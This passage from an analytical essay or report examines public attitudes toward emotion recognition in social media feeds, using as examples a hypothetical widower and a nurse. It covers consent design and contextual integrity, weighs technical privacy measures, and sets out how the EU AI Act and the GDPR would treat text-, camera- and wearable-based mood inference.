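People who say they dislike emotion recognition may partly be objecting to being tracked at all. Suppose a social media company learns from a widower's phone that he visits a cemetery every Sunday. He might object to the company knowing where he goes, to its conclusion that he is grieving, or to both. If he objects only to the tracking, a promise never to infer his feelings will not reassure him.

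*Distinguishing Emotion AI*, a study published in 2025, examined how attitudes vary with the data the software uses and with who receives the result. Americans rated emotion AI 1.49 points lower than AI in general, according to a summary in Own Your AI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. This figure needs some caution, because Own Your AI sells AI consulting and one row of a comparison in its summary puts people of colour in a column for people without disabilities.

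Precise location was the most sensitive input, at 5.68 on a scale from 1 to 7. Spoken words scored 5.55, digital communications 5.46, facial expressions 5.44, written words 5.32 and use of a device 5.20. General information about a person's surroundings scored lowest, at 4.78.

If these figures are right, people are about as protective of the data that platforms already hold as they are of their faces. The figures for facial expressions and device use differ by only 0.24 points, and device use includes the scrolling and pausing that feeds depend on. A company that stopped using cameras and relied on behavioural data would avoid much of the bad publicity, but most of the discomfort would remain.

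Location ranks highest, which suggests that tracking accounts for some of the worry. Location data usually reveals less about a person's feelings than their voice or face does, but it shows where they live. People also rated emotion AI lower than AI in general, which suggests that inferring emotions adds a separate worry. Separating the two properly would require asking people about the same data twice, once when a company only stores it and once when the company infers a feeling from it.

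The recipients that caused most concern were data brokers (an average of 5.35), future employers and governments, all of which can do more to a person than a music app can. P2, one of the Michigan interviewees, had a similar worry about people with direct power over her. Because concern depended on the recipient, a platform's promise to keep its estimates of mood inside its own ranking system might reassure some people, if they believed it.

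### Who is more worried

Age made the biggest difference in the British survey. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% were comfortable with the use of deepfakes and bots for political and social causes, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64 and 5% of those aged 75 and over. The share worried about artificial popularity ranged from 60% among people aged 35 to 44 to 90% in the oldest group.

Younger people were more relaxed, but many were still worried. Among those aged 25 to 34, 72% worried about telling what was real, the same share as in the whole sample, so at least 6% of them must have been both comfortable with the tools and worried about them. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether these people will grow warier as they age or stay more comfortable than their parents. In the focus groups, people of different ages gave largely similar reasons for fearing manipulation.

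Differences by race are less simple than the publicity for the American survey suggests. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information says that minorities and disabled people were significantly less comfortable with emotion AI. This holds for disabled people, but the same article later reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews.

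The exceptions are at least plausible, because a wrong reading in a job interview or on a street with cameras can keep someone from getting a job or draw police attention. Lauren Rhue's tests also showed that such readings can be biased against Black people. But the article doesn't explain the pattern, and people of colour's greater comfort in most other settings doesn't mean the software works well for them. They may have heard less about its mistakes, or expect more from AI generally.

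The last explanation has some support. Andalibi, Ingber and other researchers asked over 700 Americans about AI as a whole, including extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and minority participants so that each group was large enough to study. Trans, nonbinary and disabled people had more negative attitudes than others, and people of colour had more positive ones (University of Michigan School of Information, *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely view AI negatively*). Some of the apparent concern about emotion recognition may therefore reflect attitudes to AI in general.

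In the 2025 study of input data, gender minorities also rated several kinds of input as more sensitive, including facial expressions, spoken words and eye movement, according to Own Your AI. Its summary shows that neurodivergent people were more sensitive about nearly everything. Software trained on other people's expressions might well misread them, but people may also want to keep a correct reading private. For example, a trans teenager who feels happier after changing their name may not want an app to detect that before their parents notice.

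Bakir and colleagues consulted disabled people separately because emotion recognition might help some of them communicate or work, but might also be used to judge them by other people's idea of normal. Some answers from these groups were favourable and others were critical. Brenda thought that children would love a toy dinosaur's reactions, while Ruby, who had been bringing up children for nine years, did not want parenting advice from it.

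All these comparisons are between averages, so they don't show what any particular disabled or trans person thinks. They also come almost entirely from two countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain, warns against generalising to other regions because attitudes can vary greatly between cultures.

### People who want it, and people who have stopped objecting

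Some people like systems that respond to feelings when the benefit is clear. *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation* reports a survey about care at home for older people and those recovering from illness. Both prospective users and family caregivers were broadly favourable to devices that recognise emotions, and there was substantial interest in trying them. Respondents still worried about misuse and mistakes, preferred less intrusive sensors and wanted people to stay in control.

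That is good evidence that people don't reject emotion recognition in every setting. It is weaker evidence about attitudes to social media, because a device that detects distress in a man recovering from a stroke is obviously useful, and his family may be in the next room. Personalising a feed offers a smaller benefit, and the company has another reason for wanting to know how its users feel.

People can also enjoy personalised content without accepting how it is chosen. Emily liked relevant advertisements, and it would be wrong to treat her as confused or manipulated for saying so. But her answer supports personalisation more clearly than it supports emotion recognition, because a platform can often find relevant advertisements from what she buys and reads, without estimating her mood.

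Other people put up with emotion recognition. In *Human first please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023), which considers emotional AI in Amazon's and Spotify's recommendations, "resignation" is one of four themes in what British participants said, alongside "usefulness". The study probably draws on the same focus groups, whose story included a smart assistant and a music service, so it shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. The finding helps explain why people might keep using a service they dislike. They may think every company does the same, or that the decision was never theirs.

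Surveys measure resignation poorly. A person who thinks "they do it anyway" might honestly tick "comfortable", "uncomfortable" or "don't know". The 22% who chose "don't know" about deepfakes and bots for political causes may include people who had never thought about the subject, people who could see both sides and people who no longer saw the point in having a view.

Many people have probably never thought about emotion recognition on social media. Georgia Tech (2025) states that most people don't know emotion AI exists, but gives no figures. Its researchers Noura Howell, Xingyu Li and Alexandra Teixeira Riggs ran workshops in Atlanta where people could try the technology and then discuss it, which gave them a better basis for an opinion than reading a sentence in a questionnaire would.

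Knowledge of AI in general is also patchy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. On average, respondents correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about it. Random guessing would have produced about the same score if they had to call each statement accurate or inaccurate, with no "don't know" option. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

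Awareness of emotion recognition is low, and people who have never heard of it can't already be worried about it. The surveys measure how uneasy people become when someone describes it to them, rather than existing public anxiety. That unease can still be a considered judgement, since people can object to something on first hearing about it.

Continued use of social media is also a poor test of concern. P2 and P12 both stayed on Facebook, but people usually can't keep their friends' posts and decline only the ranking. Staying therefore shows that they prefer the service as a whole to leaving, even if they object to parts of it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who express strong concern in a survey would act on it.

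People also judge a technology differently for themselves than for others. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults about chatbots and robots with social skills. Far more supported such agents existing for other people than wanted to use one themselves. Some of the Michigan interviewees felt the same about automated help. Surveys may therefore find much more approval when people are asked whether a feature should be available than when they are asked whether they would turn it on.

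### How a question changes the answer

The toy questions in the British survey show roughly how much wording can matter. When the same people were asked about the same toy, 34% were uncomfortable with it as a bit of fun, while 68% had concerns about its data. At least 34% must therefore have worried about the data without rejecting the idea that the toy sounded fun. A newspaper could truthfully report either that a third of adults dislike emotional toys or that two thirds are worried about them.

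Neither figure is wrong, because the questions are about different things, but the wording of each statement also influences the answers slightly. "I would have concerns about where the emotion data about conversations would go" suggests that there is something to be concerned about, and gives the example of advertisers selling the child more toys. To agree with the positive statement, people have to think the toy sounds like fun and also wish they'd had one. Someone who was happy with their own childhood toys could approve of this one and still disagree.

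Bakir and colleagues acknowledge that the toy statements combined too many ideas, and that people may have found the phrase "digital manipulation tools" more negative than intended. They meant tools that alter content, as in manipulating a photograph, but few people would understand the word that way in a question about politics. This probably raised the 59%, 72% and 73% figures, though nobody knows by how much. However, they did offer a positive statement for every use, and answering online spares people the embarrassment of telling an interviewer what they think.

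The stated purpose of emotion recognition can also affect survey answers. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi gave samples of 300 and 385 Americans short descriptions of the technology, varying the kind of input and which of 14 purposes it served, all meant to benefit workers or patients. People's judgements about privacy shifted with the purpose. When a survey gives no purpose, people supply their own, which will depend on recent experiences such as reading about a data scandal or getting a breathing reminder from a watch.

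Researchers could fairly easily measure how wording affects people's discomfort with a mood-responsive feed. They could tell everyone, "A social media company estimates from what you write and how you scroll whether you are sad, and uses this to choose which posts you see." A random third would read only this. Another third would also read that the company wants to help people feel better, and the remaining third would also read that it wants people to stay on the app longer. If 50% of one group were uncomfortable and 60% of another, detecting the difference would take about 390 people in each group. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 1,560 in each. A national survey of ordinary size could therefore detect any large effect of the wording.

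The feed was still hypothetical, as in the Michigan interviews. People give up nothing by rejecting an imaginary feed, which can raise the level of worry they report, but they also haven't had a bad experience with one, which can lower it.

### Asking about inferences people have seen

Some researchers now avoid part of this problem by showing people real inferences about themselves, which the Michigan interviewees could only imagine. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 people uploaded their ChatGPT histories. Software produced 7,395 inferences from 3,746 of their messages, and each person rated about 12 of the inferences. Participants then reported how the inferences made them feel, using words such as "interested", "upset" and "nervous".

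*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) separates questions that surveys often combine. It asks participants how accurate an AI's inference from their phone data is and how comfortable they are with it. It also asks whether they would be surprised that a person could make the inference, and whether they are surprised that an app can. Applied to moods, these questions could test P7's view that an accurate reading would feel worse than a wrong one, and show whether people object to the inference itself or to software making it. The wording needs care because the accuracy scale runs from "Accurate" to "Extremely Inaccurate", which makes the accurate end easier to choose.

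*Through Their Eyes* (2025) describes interviews, conducted in Chinese, about AI that infers private attributes from the videos people upload to social media, and about what people do to prevent it. The interviews extend the subject beyond Britain and the United States, although a private attribute can be quite different from a passing mood.

Using real inferences creates a different problem because people have to hand over their data first. People willing to give strangers months of their chatbot conversations are probably less worried about privacy than average, and someone with P3's objections would be unlikely to volunteer.

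## Whether users could validly consent to a mood-responsive feed

A platform could respond to public unease by using emotion recognition only on people who agree to it. Facebook counted acceptance of its data policy as consent to the 2012 experiment, which did little to satisfy its critics. A clearer request for consent might do better, but agreeing to have one's mood estimated is harder than agreeing to share a photograph, because users have to judge conclusions the company has not yet drawn.

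### Sharing a post without sharing a feeling

Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest greets the priest and says he was that first person. Neither man has said that the guest is a murderer, but anyone who heard both remarks can work it out.

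A widower told his friends about a birthday. The platform inferred from his caption and scrolling that he was sad, which he had told nobody.

Permission to hold data is different from permission to draw conclusions from it, though Nissenbaum finds that companies usually treat them as the same. She argues that, if anything, the stricter rule should apply to both. If a shop can work out that a customer is pregnant from the vitamins and toiletries she buys, her shopping list deserves some of the protection that people expect for information about a pregnancy.

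If data counted as sensitive whenever software might infer something sensitive from it, almost all data would be sensitive, since software might infer anything from anything. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, reply that many claims about what software can infer are exaggerated. They use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated idea onto data that barely represents it, because the data is easy to get. One of their examples is a 2016 study that used a phone's motion sensor to detect emotions.

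Bad inferences can do harm too. Suppose a nurse reads about grief every night for a course, and the software labels her as bereaved. She has revealed nothing true about her feelings, but her feed fills with advice for widows, and her husband sees it. The label may also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Engelmann and Nissenbaum note that a person with an estimated probability of 80% gets the label if the developers set the cut-off at 79%, but not if they set it at 81%.

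### The setting in which he shared it

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), holds that personal information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, patients expect a doctor to pass their symptoms to a specialist but not to their employer. Privacy in this sense means appropriate sharing rather than secrecy. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the theory has become perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded privacy scholars.

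To apply it, one describes a flow of information by five features and compares them with what people expect. Suppose the widower announced his wife's death and funeral date in the spring, and the platform now uses that post to help estimate his mood and choose recommendations.

| Feature | The announcement | The mood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | His wife and himself | Himself |
| Sender | Himself | The platform's software |
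| Recipient | His friends, through the platform | The platform's ranking system |
| Type of information | A death and a funeral | How sad he probably is tonight |
| Condition of the flow | He chose to tell them | He accepted general terms years ago |

The platform could object that it already had the post, but it had the post in order to show it to his friends. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the use of the information as a sixth feature, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. Adding it would help here, because the same company both displays the announcement and analyses it.

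Under this theory, breaking a norm is not always wrong. Nissenbaum would next ask whose interests the new flow serves, how it affects wider values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. People announce a death partly to bring others together, and if they learn that the announcement changes their feed for months, some will keep quiet and fewer friends will come to the funeral. But few people would object if the platform used the announcement to stop suggesting anniversary presents, which would not require estimating how the user feels.

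The theory is less useful when norms are unsettled. Platforms have ranked posts for so long that a company could call any use of them for ranking normal. Nissenbaum accepts that a practice may become established because powerful organisations favour it, so established norms have to pass the same ethical test. Clicks and pauses are a harder problem because they have no obvious meaning when the platform records them, and Nissenbaum admits that the theory's norms don't cover such data at all. In the earlier example, the widower's behaviour counted for more than his caption and photograph together.

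### A box with an "Allow" button

Suppose a widower opens the app at half past midnight and sees a box headed "Use my mood to improve my feed", with the buttons "Allow" and "Not now". The box meets none of the conditions for valid consent. He should understand what will happen, agree to a specific purpose, be able to refuse without losing the service, and be able to withdraw and have the inferences deleted. The platform should also avoid asking him while he is vulnerable.

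Users could easily take "my mood" in a consent request to mean something they will enter themselves, perhaps by choosing an emoji. They can't tell that software will estimate it from their pauses and from comments they deleted. Permission requests on phones have a similar weakness. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Android's requests name the data an app wants without giving a reason. Apple makes developers state one, but neither company can check what happens on a developer's own servers. More explanation may not be enough. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argues that even with clearer policies, we can't assume people understand every relevant fact when a website asks for consent.

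Showing people some inferences may inform their consent better than a description would. In the smartphone study, 465 people let a language model draw conclusions from data such as their contacts, calendars and up to ten photographs. Seeing the results significantly changed what they said they would share in future. Doing this with moods would require the platform to analyse the widower before he had agreed. It could instead use an invented person's evening as the example, or offer a one-night trial and delete the results.

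"Improve my feed" is also too vague to be a purpose. The same estimate of a user's mood could move distressing stories down when he is sad or, in a model designed to increase engagement, move them up. He should know which he is agreeing to. People take purpose into account when deciding what to share. *Contextual Consent* (2017) cites research in which people were more willing to share their location with a study of location sharing than with a health study.

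"Not now" only postpones the question until the consent box reappears. A real "No" would be permanent, as easy to press as "Yes", and would stop the platform from estimating the user's mood at all, while leaving them with the feed they have today. Someone like P12, who stayed on Facebook for her friends, can't easily refuse by leaving. Even with a real "No", the platform could not promise that a user's mood would have no effect on their feed, because ordinary engagement ranking responds to behaviour, which mood can influence.

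If he agrees and later changes his mind, switching the feature off might not delete a year of old estimates or his personal baseline. Deleting the birthday post wouldn't necessarily delete what the software had inferred from it. If the company has used his estimates to train a model for everyone, their influence is much harder to remove, so the company should need separate permission for that training. *AnnoSense* (2025), a paper on collecting emotional data in everyday life, identifies emotional privacy as a key reason people avoid such tools and recommends letting people review and delete their data.

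The widower should also be able to correct the estimates. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) argues that existing work on privacy leaves open who has the final say over what an emotion means. For a feed, the user should have it. If he changes "sad" to "tired", the feed should act on "tired", even if a friend would say he was fooling himself.

The timing is the last problem. A company might get the most agreement by asking when its software detects sadness, but it would then be exploiting the sadness, and would already have made the inference. Barring bereaved people from the choice would be no better, since grief can last for years and the widower makes more serious decisions every week. The platform could instead ask everyone at a time unrelated to mood, let them answer later, and ask again after a few months. A better box might read:

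> Each evening, software would estimate from your posts and scrolling how likely you are to be sad. If the estimate is high, we would move distressing posts lower in your feed. The estimate will often be wrong. We would not use it for advertising or to keep you here longer. You can see, correct or delete it at any time. If you say no, your feed will stay as it is.

The buttons would be "Yes, for three months" and "No". This would be a large improvement, but the widower would still have to trust the promise about advertising, and many people would press a button without reading so much text.

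*Contextual Consent* describes software that asks for consent less often by working out what people normally consider appropriate in each setting. That may suit routine sharing, but predicting what the widower would allow is another inference about him. The feed's software could also make fewer estimates of mood. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents a system that can decline to predict, and recommends informing the people the system monitors. The system has a mathematical limit on its average error across conversations, but the widower would want to know the error rate among the predictions it does make, which the limit doesn't cover.

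### People who never saw the box

The birthday photograph shows his daughter, and his sister-in-law's comments reveal a good deal about her emotional state. His consent can't cover either of them. The smartphone study found that a language model could often make accurate and invasive inferences about people in a user's social circle. Its software kept the organisation listed for each contact because people often use that field to record how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder".

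A platform could limit the problem by using only the consenting person's own words and behaviour, ignoring other people's faces and keeping no estimates about anyone else. In the widower's case the system would lose little information, because the photograph had a weight of only 0.1. A system that relied on friends' comments, as Facebook's suicide screening does, would lose more.

Nissenbaum notes that a parent's consent for a child may be necessary, sufficient or both, depending on the norm. But a teenager may want to hide a feeling from a parent, so it would be safer to require consent from both the parent and the teenager, and to keep the emotion estimates from the parent. There is little reason to offer children a mood-responsive feed until someone shows that it helps them.

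### Whether consent can excuse manipulation

Some people would object even to the better box, because they think that no one can validly agree to be manipulated. The argument runs as follows:

1. A feed can manipulate people's emotions and, through them, their behaviour.
2. Emotions affect how people weigh up what to do.
3. A feed can therefore interfere with how people weigh up what to do.
4. Consent is valid only if people have weighed the relevant reasons for themselves.
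5. Manipulation keeps the manipulator's reasons from them.
6. People therefore can't validly consent to being manipulated.

The first three steps come from Lydia Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, which uses them to argue that AI systems could restrict people's autonomy. Farina doesn't claim that consent never helps. The other steps extend the argument, using Farina's account of how manipulation differs from ordinary influence. If a friend texts to suggest a run because they know you want to get fit, you know their reason. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous with lies and hiding his reasons for telling them.

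To support the first step, Farina imagines a feed that has learned that a user stays longer when angry. It recommends an article on a subject that once provoked her into an angry comment, she comments again, and the replies keep her there. Farina assumes that future software will recognise emotions accurately, although current software does not. The experiments on X found that hostile posts change anger only modestly. The step is still plausible, since Farina claims only that a feed can manipulate people, and a company might do this through carelessness or on purpose.

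The second step is widely accepted in some form. On one view, feelings are moral judgements, and people use reasoning to make excuses for them afterwards. On a milder view, feelings draw attention to what a person values. The milder view is enough for the argument, but the stronger one creates a problem. If people never weigh reasons before deciding, the fourth step would rule out all consent.

One reply is that the widower may want a feed that lifts his mood, just as he might ask a friend to take him out on his wife's birthday and keep the conversation on football. Farina accepts that people who struggle to control an emotion may prefer help in steering away from it. With both the feed and the friend, he knows who is influencing him, how and why, so the fifth step doesn't apply. He isn't being manipulated, so his consent isn't needed to excuse manipulation.

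A user's consent to a mood-responsive feed is valid only if the company's real reasons for adjusting the feed are the ones it gave. If the company promises to lift users' moods but chooses whichever setting keeps them scrolling longest, they haven't consented to what it is doing. Users also can't see each change to their feed. People often agree to things they won't witness, such as surgery under anaesthetic, but their consent wouldn't excuse a surgeon who removed something else. The company should therefore let users check afterwards which posts it moved and why.

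If the feed has cheered him up over the three months, it may also have made him feel warmly towards the platform that is now asking him to renew. The platform could give him a fairer comparison by switching the feature off for a week before asking.

### Letting people see the inference

Tweet Moodifier, an early browser extension tested by Saldías and Picard (2019), shows how a platform could make its inferences visible. It put a green border around positive tweets and a red one around negative tweets. Users could filter their feeds to show only one kind, correct a label for themselves or remove the extension at any time. If someone spent over 15 minutes looking only at negative tweets, a message blinked until they went back to their normal feed. The extension classified the tone of tweets and did not estimate the reader's mood.

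The study followed 55 people who used the extension for at least a week. Among the 24 who also saw statistics on the tone of their own tweets, the share of neutral tweets rose from 62.8% to 79.7%, while the share of positive ones fell from 34.7% to 16.9%. The 28 who didn't see these statistics showed no significant change. But users averaged only about 11 tweets each, and the differences were only just statistically significant, so the result needs repeating.

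Saldías and Picard interpret the change as greater emotional awareness. It could also be caution, which P10 expected from people who know software is judging their feelings. Of the 28 people who completed the final survey, 75% said the tool had helped them understand the emotions they consumed. Their accuracy in naming the main tone of their own tweets rose from 41% to 50%. Scores on a depression questionnaire did not improve.

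The extension was far more transparent than the 2012 experiment, but not fully transparent. Saldías and Picard told users what data it collected, but not that they would measure changes in what users posted. They also analysed public tweets from 5,089 accounts that the users followed, whose owners had not installed the extension.

Seeing inferences about oneself may be less upsetting than the Michigan interviews suggest. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, the 18 participants reacted to 215 inferences from their own chats with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one that made them uncomfortable. Some wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences, while others accepted accurate ones but wanted to restrict who could use them. Even participants who were very concerned about privacy were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but they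 were much less comfortable with advertisers doing so. However, people who volunteer their chats are probably less worried about privacy than average.

A platform that hid its inferences would get none of these corrections. The nurse would keep receiving advice for widows and have no way to find out why.

### What technical measures protect

Engineers have tried to solve some of these problems in software. Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024. Most name no particular setting, and none lists social media. Each of the main measures would leave some problems unsolved in a mood-responsive feed.

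| Measure | How it works | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Phones train a shared model without sending raw data to a central server | The model still estimates moods |
| Differential privacy | Random noise hides whether any one person's data was used | The same |
| Adversarial learning | A model learns to ignore details such as age or identity | It usually keeps the emotion |
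| Data perturbation | Software alters or removes part of the data | Usually the same |
| Encryption | Only someone with the key can read the data | The company may hold the key |

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, where developers choose ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so someone looking at the finished model could learn very little about whether the widower's posts helped to train it. The model could still estimate tonight that he is sad. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) proposes using the norms of each setting to choose ε. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but it wouldn't determine whether anyone should estimate his mood.

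Chowdhary and colleagues found 33 papers on preventing exposure of the input data, such as faces or recordings, and 19 of those used federated learning. Twenty-six papers dealt with the risk that the data could reveal sensitive information, usually things like identity, age or gender, and four dealt with surveillance. Some papers appear in more than one group.

Only six papers considered what makes an inferred emotion sensitive, and only two tried to stop software from inferring it. Low and colleagues altered images of faces to hide the fleeting expressions that people try to suppress. Testa and colleagues added noise to speech so that a smart speaker could still transcribe the words but software could not classify the emotion. Only one paper included a user study, on what data drivers would want a car to collect.

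Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical measures alone probably can't solve the privacy problems of emotion recognition. That seems right, but protecting the input data still matters. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data that the broker Gravy Analytics had gathered from thousands of apps, and a similar theft of emotional data would be at least as bad.

Processing everything on the phone would reduce that danger. The widower's phone could download a batch of posts, estimate his mood and reorder the posts without sending the estimate anywhere. *EmotionAI* (2026) describes a speech system that works locally, and warns that anyone who deploys it must still document consent, storage and deletion. Local processing doesn't make the software accurate. On recordings from a different collection, the system almost never identified sadness correctly, with an F1 score of 0.010.

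The phone may also reveal the estimate indirectly. In the earlier ranking example, with L at 0.5, the comic clip comes first only when the estimated probability of sadness is above 0.5. If the app reports that he saw the clip first, as engagement tracking normally would, the company can infer that the estimate was above 0.5. To prevent this, the app would have to stop reporting the order, and the company would lose data it uses to train its ranking.

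Even if the mood data never left the user's phone, the software would still estimate a mood he may not want estimated, and change what he reads because of it. The company would still write that software and choose L, so keeping the data on his phone would not give him control over how the feed influences him.

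## What the law requires of a feed that infers emotions

A platform has to obey the law even if every user agrees to a mood-responsive feed, and the rules depend largely on the data it uses. Suppose a company could offer the widower any of three versions of this feed. A text feed would estimate his mood from what he posts, reads and clicks. A camera feed would read his face while he scrolls, and a wearable feed would use the heart rate and skin temperature from his watch. All three would give the ranker the same 70% chance that he is sad, but European and American law treat them quite differently.

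### Why the EU's emotion recognition rules miss text

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data means personal data, such as a facial image, that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, even if the data can't identify them.

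The definition covers the camera feed, and very probably the wearable feed, since heart rate is a physiological characteristic. It doesn't cover the text feed, because the meaning of a caption is not a measurement of the writer's body. The European Commission, which helps to enforce the Act, confirmed in its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices that inferring emotion from written text doesn't involve biometric data, although inferring it from the way someone types does.

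A small design choice could therefore bring the text feed under the rules. Measuring the rhythm of the widower's typing would be enough, as would looking for smiles in the birthday photograph, which the image model did in the earlier design. A careful company would drop the image model, which had a weight of only 0.1. The combined estimate, before comparison with his baseline, would go from 0.66 to about 0.72, so the company could avoid the rules with little change to its estimate. It is less clear whether the rules cover pauses. The time he spends on a post shows what interests him, but a regulator could also call his scrolling rhythm a behavioural characteristic.

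The word "purpose" leaves another gap. A company could feed raw measurements of a user's face into an engagement model that learns which movements precede a click and never labels any of them "sad". It could then argue that the system's purpose is to predict clicks. A regulator might not accept this, but inferences about emotion are hard to regulate when nobody has labelled them as such.

According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers had serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues raised similar concerns about faces. But software also misreads text, and platforms have far more text and clicks than faces to analyse. Text was a better guide than faces in the Persian study described earlier, so the Act puts fewer duties on what may be the more useful method.

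The definition also excludes the recognition of physical states such as pain and fatigue. If the widower's watch estimated only that he was tired, it would not be an emotion recognition system, even if the feed responded to "tired" the same way as to "sad".

### What the AI Act requires now and what it has postponed

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as applying only to inferences from biometric data. Under that reading, an employer can't add a feed to its internal social network that infers employees' emotions from camera images, but it can add one that infers them from text without breaching the ban. The ban doesn't cover personal use of social media at home.

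A platform may offer him the camera feed, but it has to tell him that the system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not require platforms to let people refuse. The maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

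The same article of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content. They don't have to label a post just because software chose it, since the European Commission excludes recommender systems that only select or rank existing content.

The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and ensure suitable accuracy. Providers of some systems on the high-risk list can avoid these duties by showing that the systems pose little risk. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and a mood-responsive feed profiles everyone who uses it.

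These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other uses on that list, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the new date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A platform that launched a camera feed in November 2027 would therefore be exempt until it made such a change. The exemption might not last long, because platforms constantly adjust their ranking, but the company would have a reason to describe every change as minor in order to keep it.

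The amending law also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the Act against AI that very large platforms build into their own services. The office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and appoint outside experts to examine it. An official could therefore make the checks that P5, the interviewee who wanted proof instead of reassurance, could not make herself. But the office would have no emotion recognition duties to enforce for the text feed.

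### When a feed would count as manipulation

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation doesn't depend on biometric data, so it could apply to all three feeds. It has been in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A regulator would have to show each of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
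2. It materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The company would be deceiving the widower if it told him the feature would lift his mood but its engagement ranker moved distressing stories up when he was sad. He might well keep reading when he would otherwise have gone to bed. Significant harm is much harder to show, because nobody has tested such a feed on grieving people and the feed experiments found only modest effects on how people felt. The company doesn't have to intend the harm, but a regulator would need evidence that it was likely.

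In *The Price of Emotion*, Kempe (2024) imagines an online shop that tracks a customer's face and eye movements and uses them to steer the customer towards more expensive Christmas presents. Many people would call that manipulation. Under the Act, spending an extra €40 on a scarf is probably not significant harm, though repeated overspending by someone in debt might be.

A companion rule bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It too applies only where the exploitation distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Grief is not a listed vulnerability, but P2's depression might count as a disability if it were severe and long-lasting, so the same feed could be illegal for her and legal for the widower. These bans would help in an extreme case, but they are poorly suited to regulating a feed that makes many people slightly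 worse off.

### Consent and health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers all three feeds. An estimate of the widower's mood is personal data even if it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments about someone. The widower can therefore ask the platform for a copy of what it has inferred, which is much of what P7 wanted, and ask it to correct or delete that data.

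A company needs a legal basis to estimate a user's emotions. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The company might instead rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's, or argue that it needs the data to provide the service.

The second argument looks weak after *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), in which the Court doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to provide its service. The Court also held that people must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without leaving the network. The company may have to offer them an equivalent service without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". For P12, who stayed on Facebook for her friends, this is better than having to leave, but she could still have to pay for a version that doesn't estimate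 her mood.

The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent to use it, or one of a few narrow exceptions. Emotions are not on the list, so the question is whether a mood estimate reveals something about a person's health. Three rulings suggest a broad answer:

- In *OT* (2022), the Court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that this was enough for the stricter rules to apply.
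- In *Meta Platforms*, it held that the rules apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even without a prescription, and even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

None of these cases concerned emotions. "Probably sad tonight" describes most people at some point and on its own reveals little about health. A year of nightly estimates showing that the widower has been low since spring reveals much more, and the label "a depressed person", which P2 feared, is plainly about health. If the software had wrongly labelled the nurse "depressed" instead of bereaved, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that she was fine.

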